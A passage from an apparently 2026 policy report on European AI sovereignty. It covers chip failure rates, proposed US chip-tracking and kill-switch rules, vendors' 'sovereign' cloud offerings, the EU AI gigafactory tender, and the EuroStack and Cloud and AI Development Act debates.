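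This estimate is probably too pessimistic. Meta counted interruptions, many of which engineers can fix by restarting or repairing a machine. The chips were also fairly new, and electronics often fail more early on. If only a third of the failures were permanent, the cluster would still have about 86,000 chips after five years. But the estimate leaves out power supplies, cooling and network equipment, which also break, though an ally could buy those from more suppliers.

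The losses would also be hard to manage. H100s usually sit eight to a server, and at a 9% failure rate fewer than half the servers would still have all eight working after a year. Engineers would have to take parts from some servers to repair others. Failures matter most for training, because thousands of chips have to work in step and one failure can halt the whole job. Meta's run stopped unexpectedly about every three hours. Inference is less vulnerable, since a broken server need not interrupt the ones beside it.

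A government could prepare by buying spares in advance. Keeping 100,000 chips running for five years would take about 45,000 spares at the pessimistic failure rate and 15,000 at the lower one. Few finance ministries would want to pay for that many spare chips when they lose value every month, but a smaller stock would still cover a year or two of failures.

Obsolescence is a larger problem than chip failures for anyone trying to stay near the frontier, such as a company competing with OpenAI. If chip sales keep growing at their recent pace, in three years a cluster will be nearly 16 times smaller relative to new sales, while failures would remove at most a quarter of its chips. Software becomes outdated more slowly. Nvidia dropped its Volta chips from new versions of CUDA in 2025, eight years after launching them, and the old versions still run. A tax office that ran the same model every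 day could keep using an ageing cluster for a long time.

### Kill switches and location checks

All of this assumes that nobody can disable the chips remotely. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors, and the company replied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." It argued that such a switch would help hackers, and cited the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found serious flaws.

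The denial is plausible. Nvidia would lose much of its foreign business if anyone found a switch, and engineers in China have good reason to look for one. Outsiders cannot fully confirm the denial because the chip's firmware, its low-level software, is closed. Nvidia also signs the firmware cryptographically, so an operator can refuse an update it distrusts but cannot write its own. An ally worried about sabotage should therefore pay more attention to future updates and chips than to the chips and firmware it has been running for two years.

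American lawmakers have considered ways to disable exported chips. In 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster planned a bill to track exported chips and stop them from starting up if they were not properly licensed. The Chip Security Act, introduced that May, focuses on tracking. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that prohibited any feature that could disable a chip "without due process" and put off more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. The due process requirement is a real safeguard, but the United States would run that process.

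Under the bill, the location checks could be inspections, statements by the company, or "pings", in which a chip answers a signal from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be within 100 kilometres of the server. Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can't seem closer, because its reply can't arrive faster than light allows.

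The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, but its later actions suggest that Foster was right. On November 30 the company said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*,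 2026).

Nvidia has given no start date. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to detect smuggling, since it can tell whether a chip is in Frankfurt or Shanghai.

The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December. It would require the Commerce Department to write rules for tracking exported advanced chips, either by location or through inventory checks. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chairman, backed the act and two related bills on December 3, his first signal of support. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach all three to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for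 more than half a century.

Tracking could help allies. Washington proposed quotas for Poland because it feared that chips would leak to China, and it would have less reason for quotas if it knew where the chips were. But Nvidia's new requirement also applies to the European and Asian operators that sovereignty programmes favour, and it gives an American company regular information about their hardware. A cluster disconnected from the internet for security could not answer pings, so its owners would need the Commerce Department to accept inspections or written statements instead.

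### What "sovereign" products change

American vendors sell products meant to reduce an ally's exposure to these risks. Caroline Meinhardt, Juan Pava, Caroline Yee and James Landay examined them in Stanford HAI's July 2026 study. They reviewed press releases, technical blogs and partners' announcements from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, along with some press coverage, and included only flagship programmes that met set criteria. They counted Nvidia "AI factories" (ready-made AI data centres) in 25 countries and 18 OpenAI for Countries projects.

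The researchers relied on public documents, so they could establish what the vendors promise but not whether a product would keep running after an American order. Stanford HAI takes money from four of the five companies, and Landay consults for Google, but the researchers' conclusions are critical enough that favouritism does not seem to be much of a problem.

Chang (2026), in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*, says that sovereign AI products give buyers more control over location and jurisdiction, but not over the underlying technology. That is mostly right, but the products differ widely in how long they would keep running if Washington cut them off.

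- **Clouds that the American company operates.** Customers can get extra controls, such as holding their own encryption keys. The keys make it harder for Microsoft to read a ministry's data, but they do nothing to keep the service on.
- **Clouds that a local partner operates.** In France, S3NS runs Google's technology under the majority ownership of the defence company Thales, and Bleu runs Microsoft's. French staff could keep the machines going after a cut-off, but they would eventually need updates from the American supplier.
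- **Disconnected clouds.** These run on the customer's premises without a link to the supplier's global network, mainly for defence and intelligence agencies. They should last longest, although the researchers cite doubts about how disconnected some of them really are.

Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services. The promise has value because a judge might block a badly drafted order. But a company usually has to obey an order while it sues, and Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply.

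OpenAI's offer provides the least protection. It adapts its models to local languages and can run them in local data centres, but the customer never owns them, so they could disappear as Fable 5 did. OpenAI can also withdraw for its own reasons, as it did when it shelved its Stargate data centre project in Britain. Nvidia's customers do get working hardware. The Stanford researchers' main objection to Nvidia's offer is that moving to a rival such as AMD would require rewriting a lot of code, and the rival would be American too.

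The companies do not seem to have responded publicly to the study. OpenAI had already said that it was not trying to help countries own their models, so it has little to dispute. Nvidia's marketing promises countries ownership of their AI, which is harder to reconcile with the findings.

The researchers are right that these products rearrange dependence without ending it, but some rearrangements are worth paying for. A government that moves from a hosted model to its own copy of an open-weight model, on chips that its own staff run, still depends on Nvidia. But the hosted model's supplier could stop the government's work the same day, while losing Nvidia's supply would cause problems over a few years. That would give the government time to negotiate, find other suppliers or wait for a new president.

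### Weaponized interdependence, and what it costs

In their 2019 article "Weaponized Interdependence", political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained why one country can have this much power over its allies. They argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because everyone gains from joining the network that everyone else uses. A state that has legal authority over a hub, and domestic institutions able to use that authority, can watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

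Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2018, after Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran, American pressure led SWIFT to suspend Iranian banks, although the EU still supported the agreement. In AI, the CLOUD Act and chip tracking are examples of the panopticon, and the Fable 5 order is an example of the chokepoint. The theory does not require anyone to have planned this power, which grew as American firms built popular products and gained customers.

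Europe's failed attempt to hedge against US sanctions on Iran should worry supporters of sovereign compute. Britain, France and Germany set up INSTEX in 2019, a channel for trading with Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction and closed in 2023, because companies cared far more about the American market than about Iran. A fallback is of little use if the firms it depends on are afraid of Washington. An AI data centre has better prospects, since a government can use it for its own work without persuading a bank or an exporter to take a risk.

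The United States loses money and influence when it uses these powers. Sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue, according to Stanford HAI, and a government that saw an ally lose its supply would have good reason to spend less with American vendors. The June order also cut off American customers from Fable 5. The greater damage may be to the power itself, because each use gives other countries a reason to leave the hub, which Farrell and Newman expected targets to attempt.

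Allies could replace American models sooner than American chips. Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, and six years later its output of AI computing power is still a small fraction of Nvidia's, so Washington's hold on chips is likely to last. Washington can cut off models faster than any other layer, but allies can also prepare for that most easily, because the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier and a ministry can install one in advance.

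## What will the EU's AI gigafactories buy, and who will control them?

The European Union's main hedge is a plan to support up to seven AI gigafactories, data centres with at least 75,000 H100-equivalents each. European-controlled companies would have to lead them, and staff in Europe would have to run them. The chips would almost certainly be American, though, and American cloud companies could rent much of the space. By early December 2026, the EU had not picked anyone to build one.

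### From a speech in Paris to a tender

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen proposed a €20 billion fund for four gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Europe already had a network of "AI factories", which are publicly funded supercomputers with support staff for start-ups and researchers. The most powerful, JUPITER in Germany, has only about 24,000 H100-equivalents.

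The Commission then asked for expressions of interest and by June 2025 had received 76, covering 60 sites in 16 member states. These were free to submit and not binding, and the respondents did not yet know the terms of the subsidy. Von der Leyen called the private sector's response "overwhelming", and the EU increased the number of planned sites to seven in response, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*.

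In January 2026 member governments adopted Regulation 2026/150, which gave the programme its legal basis and expanded the role of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the body through which the EU and participating countries buy and run shared supercomputers. The regulation allowed direct contributions to a gigafactory, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out, but EuroHPC JU chose to support the sites by becoming their customer. It opened the tender on July 30, 2026.

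### How the money works

The EU will not own the gigafactories. Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), a consortium pays for the building, chips, electricity and staff. In return, the EU and national governments promise to buy a guaranteed share of the computing time at an agreed price for five years. They start paying only once the site has passed a technical audit and is ready to work.

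A bank should be more willing to lend to a data centre that already has a government as a customer. EuroHPC JU estimates that each site will need at least €4–5 billion. It expects the public contracts to help attract more than €20 billion of private investment (press release, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). The arrangement also protects taxpayers fairly well, because a consortium isn't paid if it never finishes its data centre.

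The EU would contribute up to €5 billion, and national governments would have to at least match it. Together these make up the €10 billion offer described in the Associated Press story *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Only €1 billion of the EU's share falls under its current long-term budget, which ends in 2027, and *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) put the amount committed at about that figure. The other €4 billion depends on a 2028–2034 budget that member governments have yet to agree on. Counting the national match, about €2 billion is firm.

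Even the €10 billion is a ceiling, because the EU's contribution can't exceed 17% of what a consortium spends on computing equipment. To get the full €1 billion available for a large site, a consortium would have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment alone, which is more than the €4–5 billion that EuroHPC JU gives as the minimum cost of an entire site. A consortium that spent close to that minimum would get considerably less than €1 billion.

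The tender divides the sites into two groups, or "lots".

| | Medium sites (Lot 1) | Large sites (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum compute at opening | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum compute after expansion | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum power after expansion | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| EU money now committed, per site | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
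| EU money that depends on the next budget, per site | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

A consortium has up to 18 months from signing its contract to open the site. Once the EU secures funding for the expansion, the consortium has up to 12 more months to complete it. A project can span several countries, but at least one of its sites must eventually reach 75,000 H100-equivalents.

At opening, a medium site could be barely bigger than JUPITER. It would not meet the EU's definition of a gigafactory until it expanded, and the EU has not secured the money for the expansion. If the next EU budget provides too little, Europe could end up with seven more data centres about JUPITER's size or somewhat larger, which would be useful but smaller than the gigafactories von der Leyen announced.

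At full size, the seven minimums add up to 600,000 H100-equivalents, slightly less than Epoch AI's middle estimate of what smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Bidders may build more, and the power requirement suggests that they will. It works out to 1.5 or 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, about what servers of actual H100s need, and newer chips do much more computation per watt. EuroHPC JU uses H100-equivalents only to compare bids and wants the latest hardware, so a site with 150 megawatts of new chips could provide well over 100,000 H100-equivalents.

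### What the public will get

EuroHPC JU wants public bodies to buy managed services rather than rent bare chips. Of the computing time they first buy, half at a medium site and 60% at a large one would come as a managed platform on which developers can train and adapt models. The rest would be finished AI services for customers without AI engineers, such as town halls and small companies. For exceptionally heavy jobs, such as training a large model, the operator must try to provide the public's computing time in one undivided block, but only on a "best-efforts" basis.

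The finished services could matter more for hedging than the chips, because they include the ready-to-use models that allies lacked in June. But the tender allows these models to be either open-source or commercial. A ministry could rely on an open-weight model in a gigafactory as a fallback, but it could lose access to an American company's closed model, as users did with Fable 5.

### The sovereignty clauses

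For this tender, EuroHPC JU defines sovereignty as the EU's ability to master key technologies and keep "autonomous control and oversight" of the gigafactory. Its rules are much stricter about who runs the gigafactory than about the technology it uses.

Every bid needs a coordinator, a company or public body incorporated in the EU and controlled by Europeans. When EuroHPC JU assesses foreign control, it considers vetoes, board seats, loans and commercial contracts as well as majority shareholdings. The coordinator must lead the project, so an American company couldn't name a small European firm as coordinator and run everything itself. A public governance body must approve any substantial change of ownership later, which would make it hard for a foreign buyer to take over a gigafactory quietly.

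A second organisation, the hosting entity, operates the site. The tender describes it as an organisation that must be established in a member state, but that description doesn't mention European ownership. Staff of the coordinator or the hosting entity must carry out the critical work inside the EU, including system administration, maintenance and disaster recovery. This is probably the most valuable clause for a government worried about a cut-off, because the people who know how to run the machines would still be there if Washington ordered an American supplier to withdraw.

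The operator must store and process all of the gigafactory's own operating data in the EU, under the law of a member state and beyond the reach of foreign law. But one sentence of this requirement protects data from the courts and security services of "ineligible" third countries, while the tender's rules on who may take part make every OECD member eligible, including the United States. Read literally, that sentence would not cover American demands for data. Other sentences refer to non-EU laws in general, and a bidder would be unwise to rely on the narrower one, but a dispute over an American warrant could depend on this wording.

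The data rules may also conflict with Nvidia's new tracking requirement for neoclouds. Under the tender, telemetry, the information machines report about their own operation, must stay in the EU, and Nvidia's tool relies on telemetry. Nvidia could perhaps process it on European servers, but the company would still be subject to American law. Bidders that rely on neoclouds will need clarification from both Nvidia and EuroHPC JU.

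Bidders should present concrete plans for cloud and AI software that Europeans develop and control, with as much open-source code as possible. They have until the fourth year after a gigafactory opens to get it running. If a consortium signed in mid-2027 and took the full 18 months to open, the software might not be running until the end of 2032, with only a year of public payments left. The deadline seems generous, because good open-source programs for scheduling jobs across thousands of chips already exist. But European software would probably still run on top of Nvidia's CUDA as long as the gigafactories used Nvidia chips.

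The tender encourages but does not require European chips, and it lets bidders judge whether those chips are mature enough. It also rewards bids that use the latest and most powerful hardware, so a sensible bidder will order from Nvidia.

A bid is ineligible if it fails any of the requirements on the coordinator's ownership, the site's location in the EU or the minimum amount of compute. EuroHPC JU judges data protection, staffing and European software at the award stage, where it compares the bids with one another. A bidder could therefore make up for a weak software plan elsewhere, unless evaluators treat the weakness as disqualifying.

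### How American companies can take part

American companies can take part in a gigafactory as partners, customers or hardware suppliers. The rules allow companies from any OECD country to join a consortium or work as subcontractors, as long as a European coordinator is in charge. EuroHPC JU says this is because the EU market might not be able to supply everything a gigafactory needs.

The exception for customers is more controversial. A consortium may sign up hyperscalers as "anchor customers", large tenants that rent a block of capacity and sell their own services from it. These tenants can keep control of their blocks, and the services they sell there can fall outside the sovereignty conditions, including the rule that data stay in the EU. The operator must still screen all of the tenants' end users. The public governance body must also approve access agreements with foreign entities that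 might raise security concerns.

Screening can keep out hostile users, but it does little to protect European users if Washington orders an American company to stop serving them. Suppose Microsoft rented 60,000 of the 100,000 H100-equivalents in a Spanish gigafactory, and Washington then forbade it to serve Spanish ministries. The ministries would lose Microsoft's services. But the machines would presumably belong to the consortium, whose coordinator could try to end the lease and give the ministries the capacity. That might take weeks and a lawsuit, and the ministries would need other software, but they would still be much better off than if Microsoft owned the building.

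Open Future, a European think tank that campaigns for public digital infrastructure, calls the arrangement a "shaky sovereignty bet". Its criticism starts from the use of public money as guaranteed demand for facilities that the tender describes as "predominantly industrial, market-driven". The worry is reasonable, because European taxpayers could pay to reduce the risk of a new data centre, and the largest American companies, which don't need their help, could then move into it.

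EuroHPC JU argues that experienced cloud companies can help a site open on time and earn money early, and it expects each bidder to show how it would expand its customer base to Europeans over time. This is a fair argument for letting hyperscalers in at the start, but it is weaker because the clauses that create the exception don't limit how much of a site they can rent or set a date by which they must leave.

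For hardware, the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, all of which are American. Buying from several of them would protect a gigafactory from one company's shortages or high prices, but an American export order could stop shipments from all three at once.

The EU had already said, in an August 2025 joint statement on trade with the United States, that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also said it would work towards security rules in line with Washington's, to keep the technology from leaking to countries of concern, and the United States said it would try to make exports easier once those rules were in place. At the exchange rate in the Associated Press story, $40 billion is about €35 billion, more than the roughly €30 billion of public and private money planned for all seven gigafactories.

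The EU's pledge to spend $40 billion on American chips seems at odds with its talk of independence. But the pledge is only a statement of intent, and the Commission can't make private companies buy anything. It may even help the EU a little, since Washington has more to lose from cutting off such a large customer. Still, the EU can't threaten to buy elsewhere while it has no real alternative to American chips.

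### Missed deadlines

EuroHPC JU originally wanted bids by November 12, 2026. On October 22, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that none had arrived and that Brussels had moved the deadline to December 3. The extension is better evidence of a problem than the lack of bids, because companies tend to submit bids of this size at the last moment.

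On November 5, EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for medium sites again, to February 4, 2027. *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) says some member states needed more time to get the money through their national budgets. A consortium can hardly finish its financial plan without a promise of the government's half of the public contribution. EuroHPC JU also discarded every draft and bid already in its online system, for what it called technical reasons, so those applicants had to start again.

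At the end of November, EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for large sites from December 3 to December 30, according to the German newspaper *Handelsblatt*, as cited in Unternehmen-Heute's *Bericht*. The likely bidders are therefore known only from their own announcements and from press reports.

The twelve-week delay for medium sites is short for public procurement but fairly long for AI. If the computing power of new chips keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, a fixed target of 75,000 H100-equivalents shrinks over those twelve weeks by about a fifth relative to what the industry is selling. The plan to choose the winners in early 2027 also looks optimistic for the medium sites, since the bids will only just have come in.

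### Who is bidding?

**Spain** has the most developed public plan, for a site at Móra la Nova in Catalonia. In June its cabinet approved €719 million for the project. *719 millones para la gigafactoría* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), citing *El País*, reports that the Spanish state would hold 47.99% of the company behind the bid and the Catalan government 1%. Telefónica, the builder ACS and Banco Santander would hold 15.67% each, and the Spanish AI company Multiverse Computing would hold 4%. Private shareholders would together have a narrow majority, but the state would be by far the largest owner.

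In September, Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) described the Spanish bid as far from meeting the EU's deadlines. On November 18, Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d'IA* (2026) reported that the Catalan government had since approved the sale of more than 13 hectares of land for the gigafactory, and that the bid was due by December 3. Only the three large sites still had that deadline, so Spain seems to be aiming for one of them.

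**A Nordic-Baltic group** made up of Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda announced its bid on November 16 (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). The group would link sites in Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia, Valmiera in Latvia and a place in Sweden it hasn't chosen yet. Nokia would build the network between the sites, while Nscale and Verda would supply the platforms for training and running models. Nscale is British, so it can join the group but can't coordinate it. Spreading a gigafactory over four countries lets four governments share the cost, and a fault or power cut in one country would leave the other sites running. But it makes training one large model harder, because the chips have to exchange results constantly over long distances.

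**Germany** wants at least one gigafactory and has several possible bidders, but none looks certain. In July, Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026) named Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of Lidl's owner, as contenders. Polarise (2026), a cloud company in Düsseldorf, said in August that it intended to bid in a consortium. The builder Hochtief, which is majority-owned by ACS, was also preparing a bid, but on December 3 *Handelsblatt* reported, citing three insiders, that Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos had pulled out of Hochtief's bid. Hochtief, Vodafone and Ionos declined to comment.

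European-owned companies can still be vulnerable to American pressure. Deutsche Telekom gets well over half its revenue from T-Mobile in the United States, and ACS gets more than half of its revenue from North America. Both could easily pass the tender's control test, because it covers foreigners' power to give a company orders, not the company's dependence on foreign markets. Companies with far smaller American businesses stayed away from INSTEX, Europe's channel for trade with Iran. A gigafactory's owners would be in a stronger position, since nobody would be asking them to trade with an enemy of the United States, but a government relying on them in a serious dispute should take their dependence on American business into account.

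### Who will fill the space?

The bluntest criticism of the tender comes from Deutsche Telekom, which the EU would very much like to take part. In November, its chief executive, Tim Höttges, said that he was disappointed by the tender and that his investors could not finance a gigafactory on the current terms. His reason, according to Bernhard's *Ausverkauft*, is that Telekom had expected public customers to take up 30–35% of a site and now thinks they would use 10–15% at most.

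Höttges's first figure matches the tender. The EU can spend up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and national governments would normally contribute the same amount, bringing the total to as much as 34%. His lower estimate is also quite plausible, because the price of computing time has to cover the building, electricity, staff and some profit as well as the equipment. If a site's revenue over five years had to be two and a half times the cost of its equipment, public purchases worth 34% of that cost would buy only about 14% of the capacity.

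He also complained that operators would have to reserve 60% of their capacity for the public sector and would lose money when that capacity sat idle. This is harder to reconcile with the tender. In its description of the large sites, 60% is the share of publicly purchased time that goes to the managed platform, which would be a small part of the whole site. He may have meant some other condition. He also had good reason to complain loudly, since the deadline had not passed and the EU might still improve its offer.

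Telekom's experience shows that Europeans will pay for AI compute in a European company's data centre. It opened an "AI factory" in Munich in February 2026, at a cost of about €1 billion, and sold all its capacity within months to customers including Siemens and Daimler Truck. It is now doubling the number of chips, all from Nvidia, for just under €250 million more. But the enlarged site will use only 20 megawatts, while a large gigafactory needs at least 150. Ferri Abolhassan, who runs Telekom's IT services arm, said that money, land and even electricity were available, but that everyone offering them asked whether he could find enough customers.

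That question also explains the exception for hyperscalers. If public bodies use only about a seventh of a gigafactory, the consortium has to sell the rest, and a single contract with Amazon or Microsoft would be much easier to borrow against than hundreds of small ones with European manufacturers. The EU could make the sites less dependent on hyperscalers by buying more of the computing time itself, but it would need more money, and it still lacks four-fifths of what it has already promised.

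## What do EuroStack's supporters want, and what do critics say?

Deutsche Telekom's main complaint about the gigafactories was a shortage of customers. EuroStack, a campaign for Europe to build its own digital technology, wants governments to address this by buying European. Critics say this would cost too much, leave Europe with worse services and provoke Washington. The EU has so far adopted part of the campaign's purchasing plan while still allowing plenty of American technology.

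### The report and the campaign

The economist Cristina Caffarra proposed EuroStack in January 2025. The pitch, EuroStack (2025), called for an industrial policy in which European businesses would pool and connect what they already had. It rejected both public ownership and self-sufficiency.

A month later, Bria, Timmers and Gernone (2025) published the fullest statement, *EuroStack*. They reported that Europe imports more than 80% of its digital technologies and infrastructure. They divided the "stack" into seven layers: raw materials and energy, chips, networks, connected devices, cloud computing, software, and data and AI. Their programme would cost about €300 billion over ten years and include a European Sovereign Tech Fund to pay for chips, AI clouds and open-source software.

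In March 2025 about a hundred companies and organisations, including Airbus and the French cloud company OVHcloud, asked the European Commission for a sovereign investment fund. They also asked for a preference for European suppliers, according to GZERO Media's *Europe's biggest companies want to "Buy European"*. A cloud company has to pay for data centres and software before it has many customers, and each new customer then costs it relatively little. A ministry that moved its contract from Amazon to OVHcloud would give OVHcloud income to borrow against and a demanding client to learn from. The ministry would have spent most of that money anyway, so its real loss would be any increase in price or drop in quality.

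### Replace, supervise or diversify

People who favour digital sovereignty disagree about what to do with American suppliers. EuroStack's industrial supporters want European companies to replace them, at least in public contracts. Others would keep American technology but have a European company run it under European law, as France does with S3NS, the Thales company that runs Google's cloud software. Free traders would keep the market open and spread the risk across several suppliers.

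If Washington ordered Google to stop supporting French ministries, a ministry that had already replaced Google would be unaffected. One that used S3NS could carry on, but without updates. One that had diversified could move its work to another supplier, but as with the gigafactories' chips, this would help only if the new supplier was not American.

Many analysts want Europe to replace only some of the foreign technology it uses. *Get over your X*, from the European foreign policy think tank ECFR, argues that Europe should start where the danger is greatest and needn't build a wholly separate system. But it proposes starting with space, chips, cloud computing and AI, which include some of the most expensive layers. Hullin (2025), who works for the foundation that commissioned the Bria report, also expects dependence to fall gradually.

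### How the Commission scores a cloud provider

In October 2025 the Commission turned the argument into a scoring system for its own cloud contracts. *Comparing the European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework with the EuroStack Proposal* (Fermigier, 2025) found a "striking convergence" between the Commission's criteria and those the EuroStack industry group had published a few weeks earlier. Fermigier, a software entrepreneur, had helped lay the campaign's groundwork, so he had reason to see its influence, but the criteria do overlap.

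The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) grades a provider on eight objectives. Supply chain counts for 20% of the final score; strategic control, day-to-day operations and technology for 15% each; legal exposure, security, and data and AI for 10% each; and environmental sustainability for 5%. The final score is the weighted average of the provider's percentage scores on each objective. A provider with half marks for supply chain and technology and full marks for everything else would score 82.5%.

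Under a weighted score alone, a company that was fully exposed to American law but perfect in every other way could still score 90%. The Commission therefore also gives each of the eight objectives a level, called a SEAL, from 0 (no sovereignty) to 4 (full sovereignty). A provider's overall level is the lowest of the eight, and the Commission rejects any bidder below the minimum level before comparing scores.

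The European Commission's tender required at least SEAL-2. According to its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, a SEAL-2 service keeps running if the provider loses access to the underlying technology, but it no longer gets updates or security patches. SEAL-3 requires a complete guarantee of continued operation and protection from non-EU law. The Commission concluded that SEAL-4 was not a relevant standard today because Europe depends on foreign chips and hardware. It also found that checking bidders' self-declarations took a lot of work, which should make other governments cautious about copying the scheme without expert staff.

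The Commission awarded the tender in 2026. It is worth up to €180 million over six years, and European Interest's *European providers win €180 million tender for sovereign cloud solutions* lists four winning bids:

- Post Telecom of Luxembourg, with OVHcloud and CleverCloud
- STACKIT, the cloud business of Lidl's owner
- Scaleway, a French cloud company
- Proximus of Belgium, with S3NS, Clarence and Mistral

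The Proximus bid relies on Google technology through S3NS and through Clarence, a Luxembourg company that offers Google's disconnected cloud. The Commission presented this as proof that non-European technology can meet sovereignty requirements under strict conditions. The outcome clearly favours supervising foreign technology over replacing it, although the other three bids would give EU institutions alternatives if Google's updates stopped. The four groups will share at most €30 million a year, which is too little to create a European rival to Amazon.

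### The Cloud and AI Development Act

A law that the European Commission proposed on June 3, 2026, would make a much larger change. The Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) reports that European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there, while three foreign hyperscalers hold over 70%. The proposal aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, partly by limiting permitting to 12 months in designated zones. It would also give AI computing time to selected European frontier-model projects.

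The Cloud and AI Development Act is still a proposal, according to EPRS's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updated on November 18. Parliament and the member governments must agree on a text before it becomes law. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that members of Parliament want the act to increase Europe's control over essential technologies and help its companies grow. If the act entered into force at the end of 2027, most of its rules would apply a year later, and public bodies that had to change suppliers could have until about the end of 2029.

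The act would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services sold to public bodies. The table summarises the criteria in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

| Level | Who may control the provider | Main conditions | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Europeans or foreigners | EU-registered company; machines and data in the EU | The provider itself |
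| 2 | Europeans, or foreigners who cannot see the data or disrupt the service | Staff in the EU; a plan for replacing foreign software | Independent auditor |
| 3 | Europeans, or companies from approved countries | Staff who are EU citizens | Independent auditor |
| 4 | Europeans only | No foreign control over the software's development | Independent auditor |

Foreign providers cannot qualify at any level if their home country requires companies to report software flaws to the government before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has such a rule, so Chinese providers would probably fail. American providers could qualify at level 1 through a European subsidiary, even though Washington could still order the parent company to cut off its customers.

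Whether Microsoft's subsidiaries qualify for level 2 depends on how strictly auditors read the rules. A foreign-controlled provider has to show that its owner's country cannot disrupt the service or make the provider enforce sanctions that EU law doesn't recognise. Read literally, that excludes Microsoft's subsidiaries, since their parent must obey American law. A lenient auditor might accept separate staff and Microsoft's promise to fight orders in court. Level 2 is easier for S3NS to reach because Thales controls it. Level 3 allows foreign-owned software if someone has audited the parts that matter for security and the provider has a plan to stop using it, so Google's technology could perhaps qualify under Thales's control, but it could not reach level 4.

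The Commission could also open level 3 to companies from "associated third countries". To qualify, a country must have no measures to force a provider to disrupt its services or to impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The June order against Anthropic was such a measure, so the United States would fail on a plain reading. But Britain and Japan, which the Commission consulted, also have sanctions and export-control laws. The Commission would have to interpret its criteria loosely to approve any major ally, and the United States would then demand the same treatment. Eurosmart (2026), an association of European digital security companies, wants the Commission to review such approvals regularly.

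Each government would decide which of its activities need levels 2 to 4 based on whether they help preserve "public order". All other public bodies would need only level 1, and any public body could buy an unrecognised service if there was no reasonable alternative or the price was disproportionate. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), by Zuzanna Warso and the University of Amsterdam's Kristina Irion, puts about 70% of activities at level 1. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* puts roughly 1% at the strictest level.

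Warso and Irion conclude that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to change it. Their objection is sound if the goal is to build a European industry, which needs the other 70% as customers, but weaker if the goal is to survive a cut-off. A country can manage for a month without its library catalogue, and the 30% should include the police, defence and hospital systems that it can't do without.

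They also criticise the exclusion of hardware from all four levels. The Commission left chips out of the new scheme after finding that they made SEAL-4 unattainable. Excluding chips does less harm than excluding software would, since installed chips should run for years without their maker's help. But the act still covers software, and AI clouds with Nvidia chips need Nvidia's drivers and usually its CUDA software. If auditors count that code as software under foreign control, an AI service on Nvidia chips could not reach level 4, the top grade. If they treat it as part of the hardware, the service could reach level 4 while depending on an American company's code.

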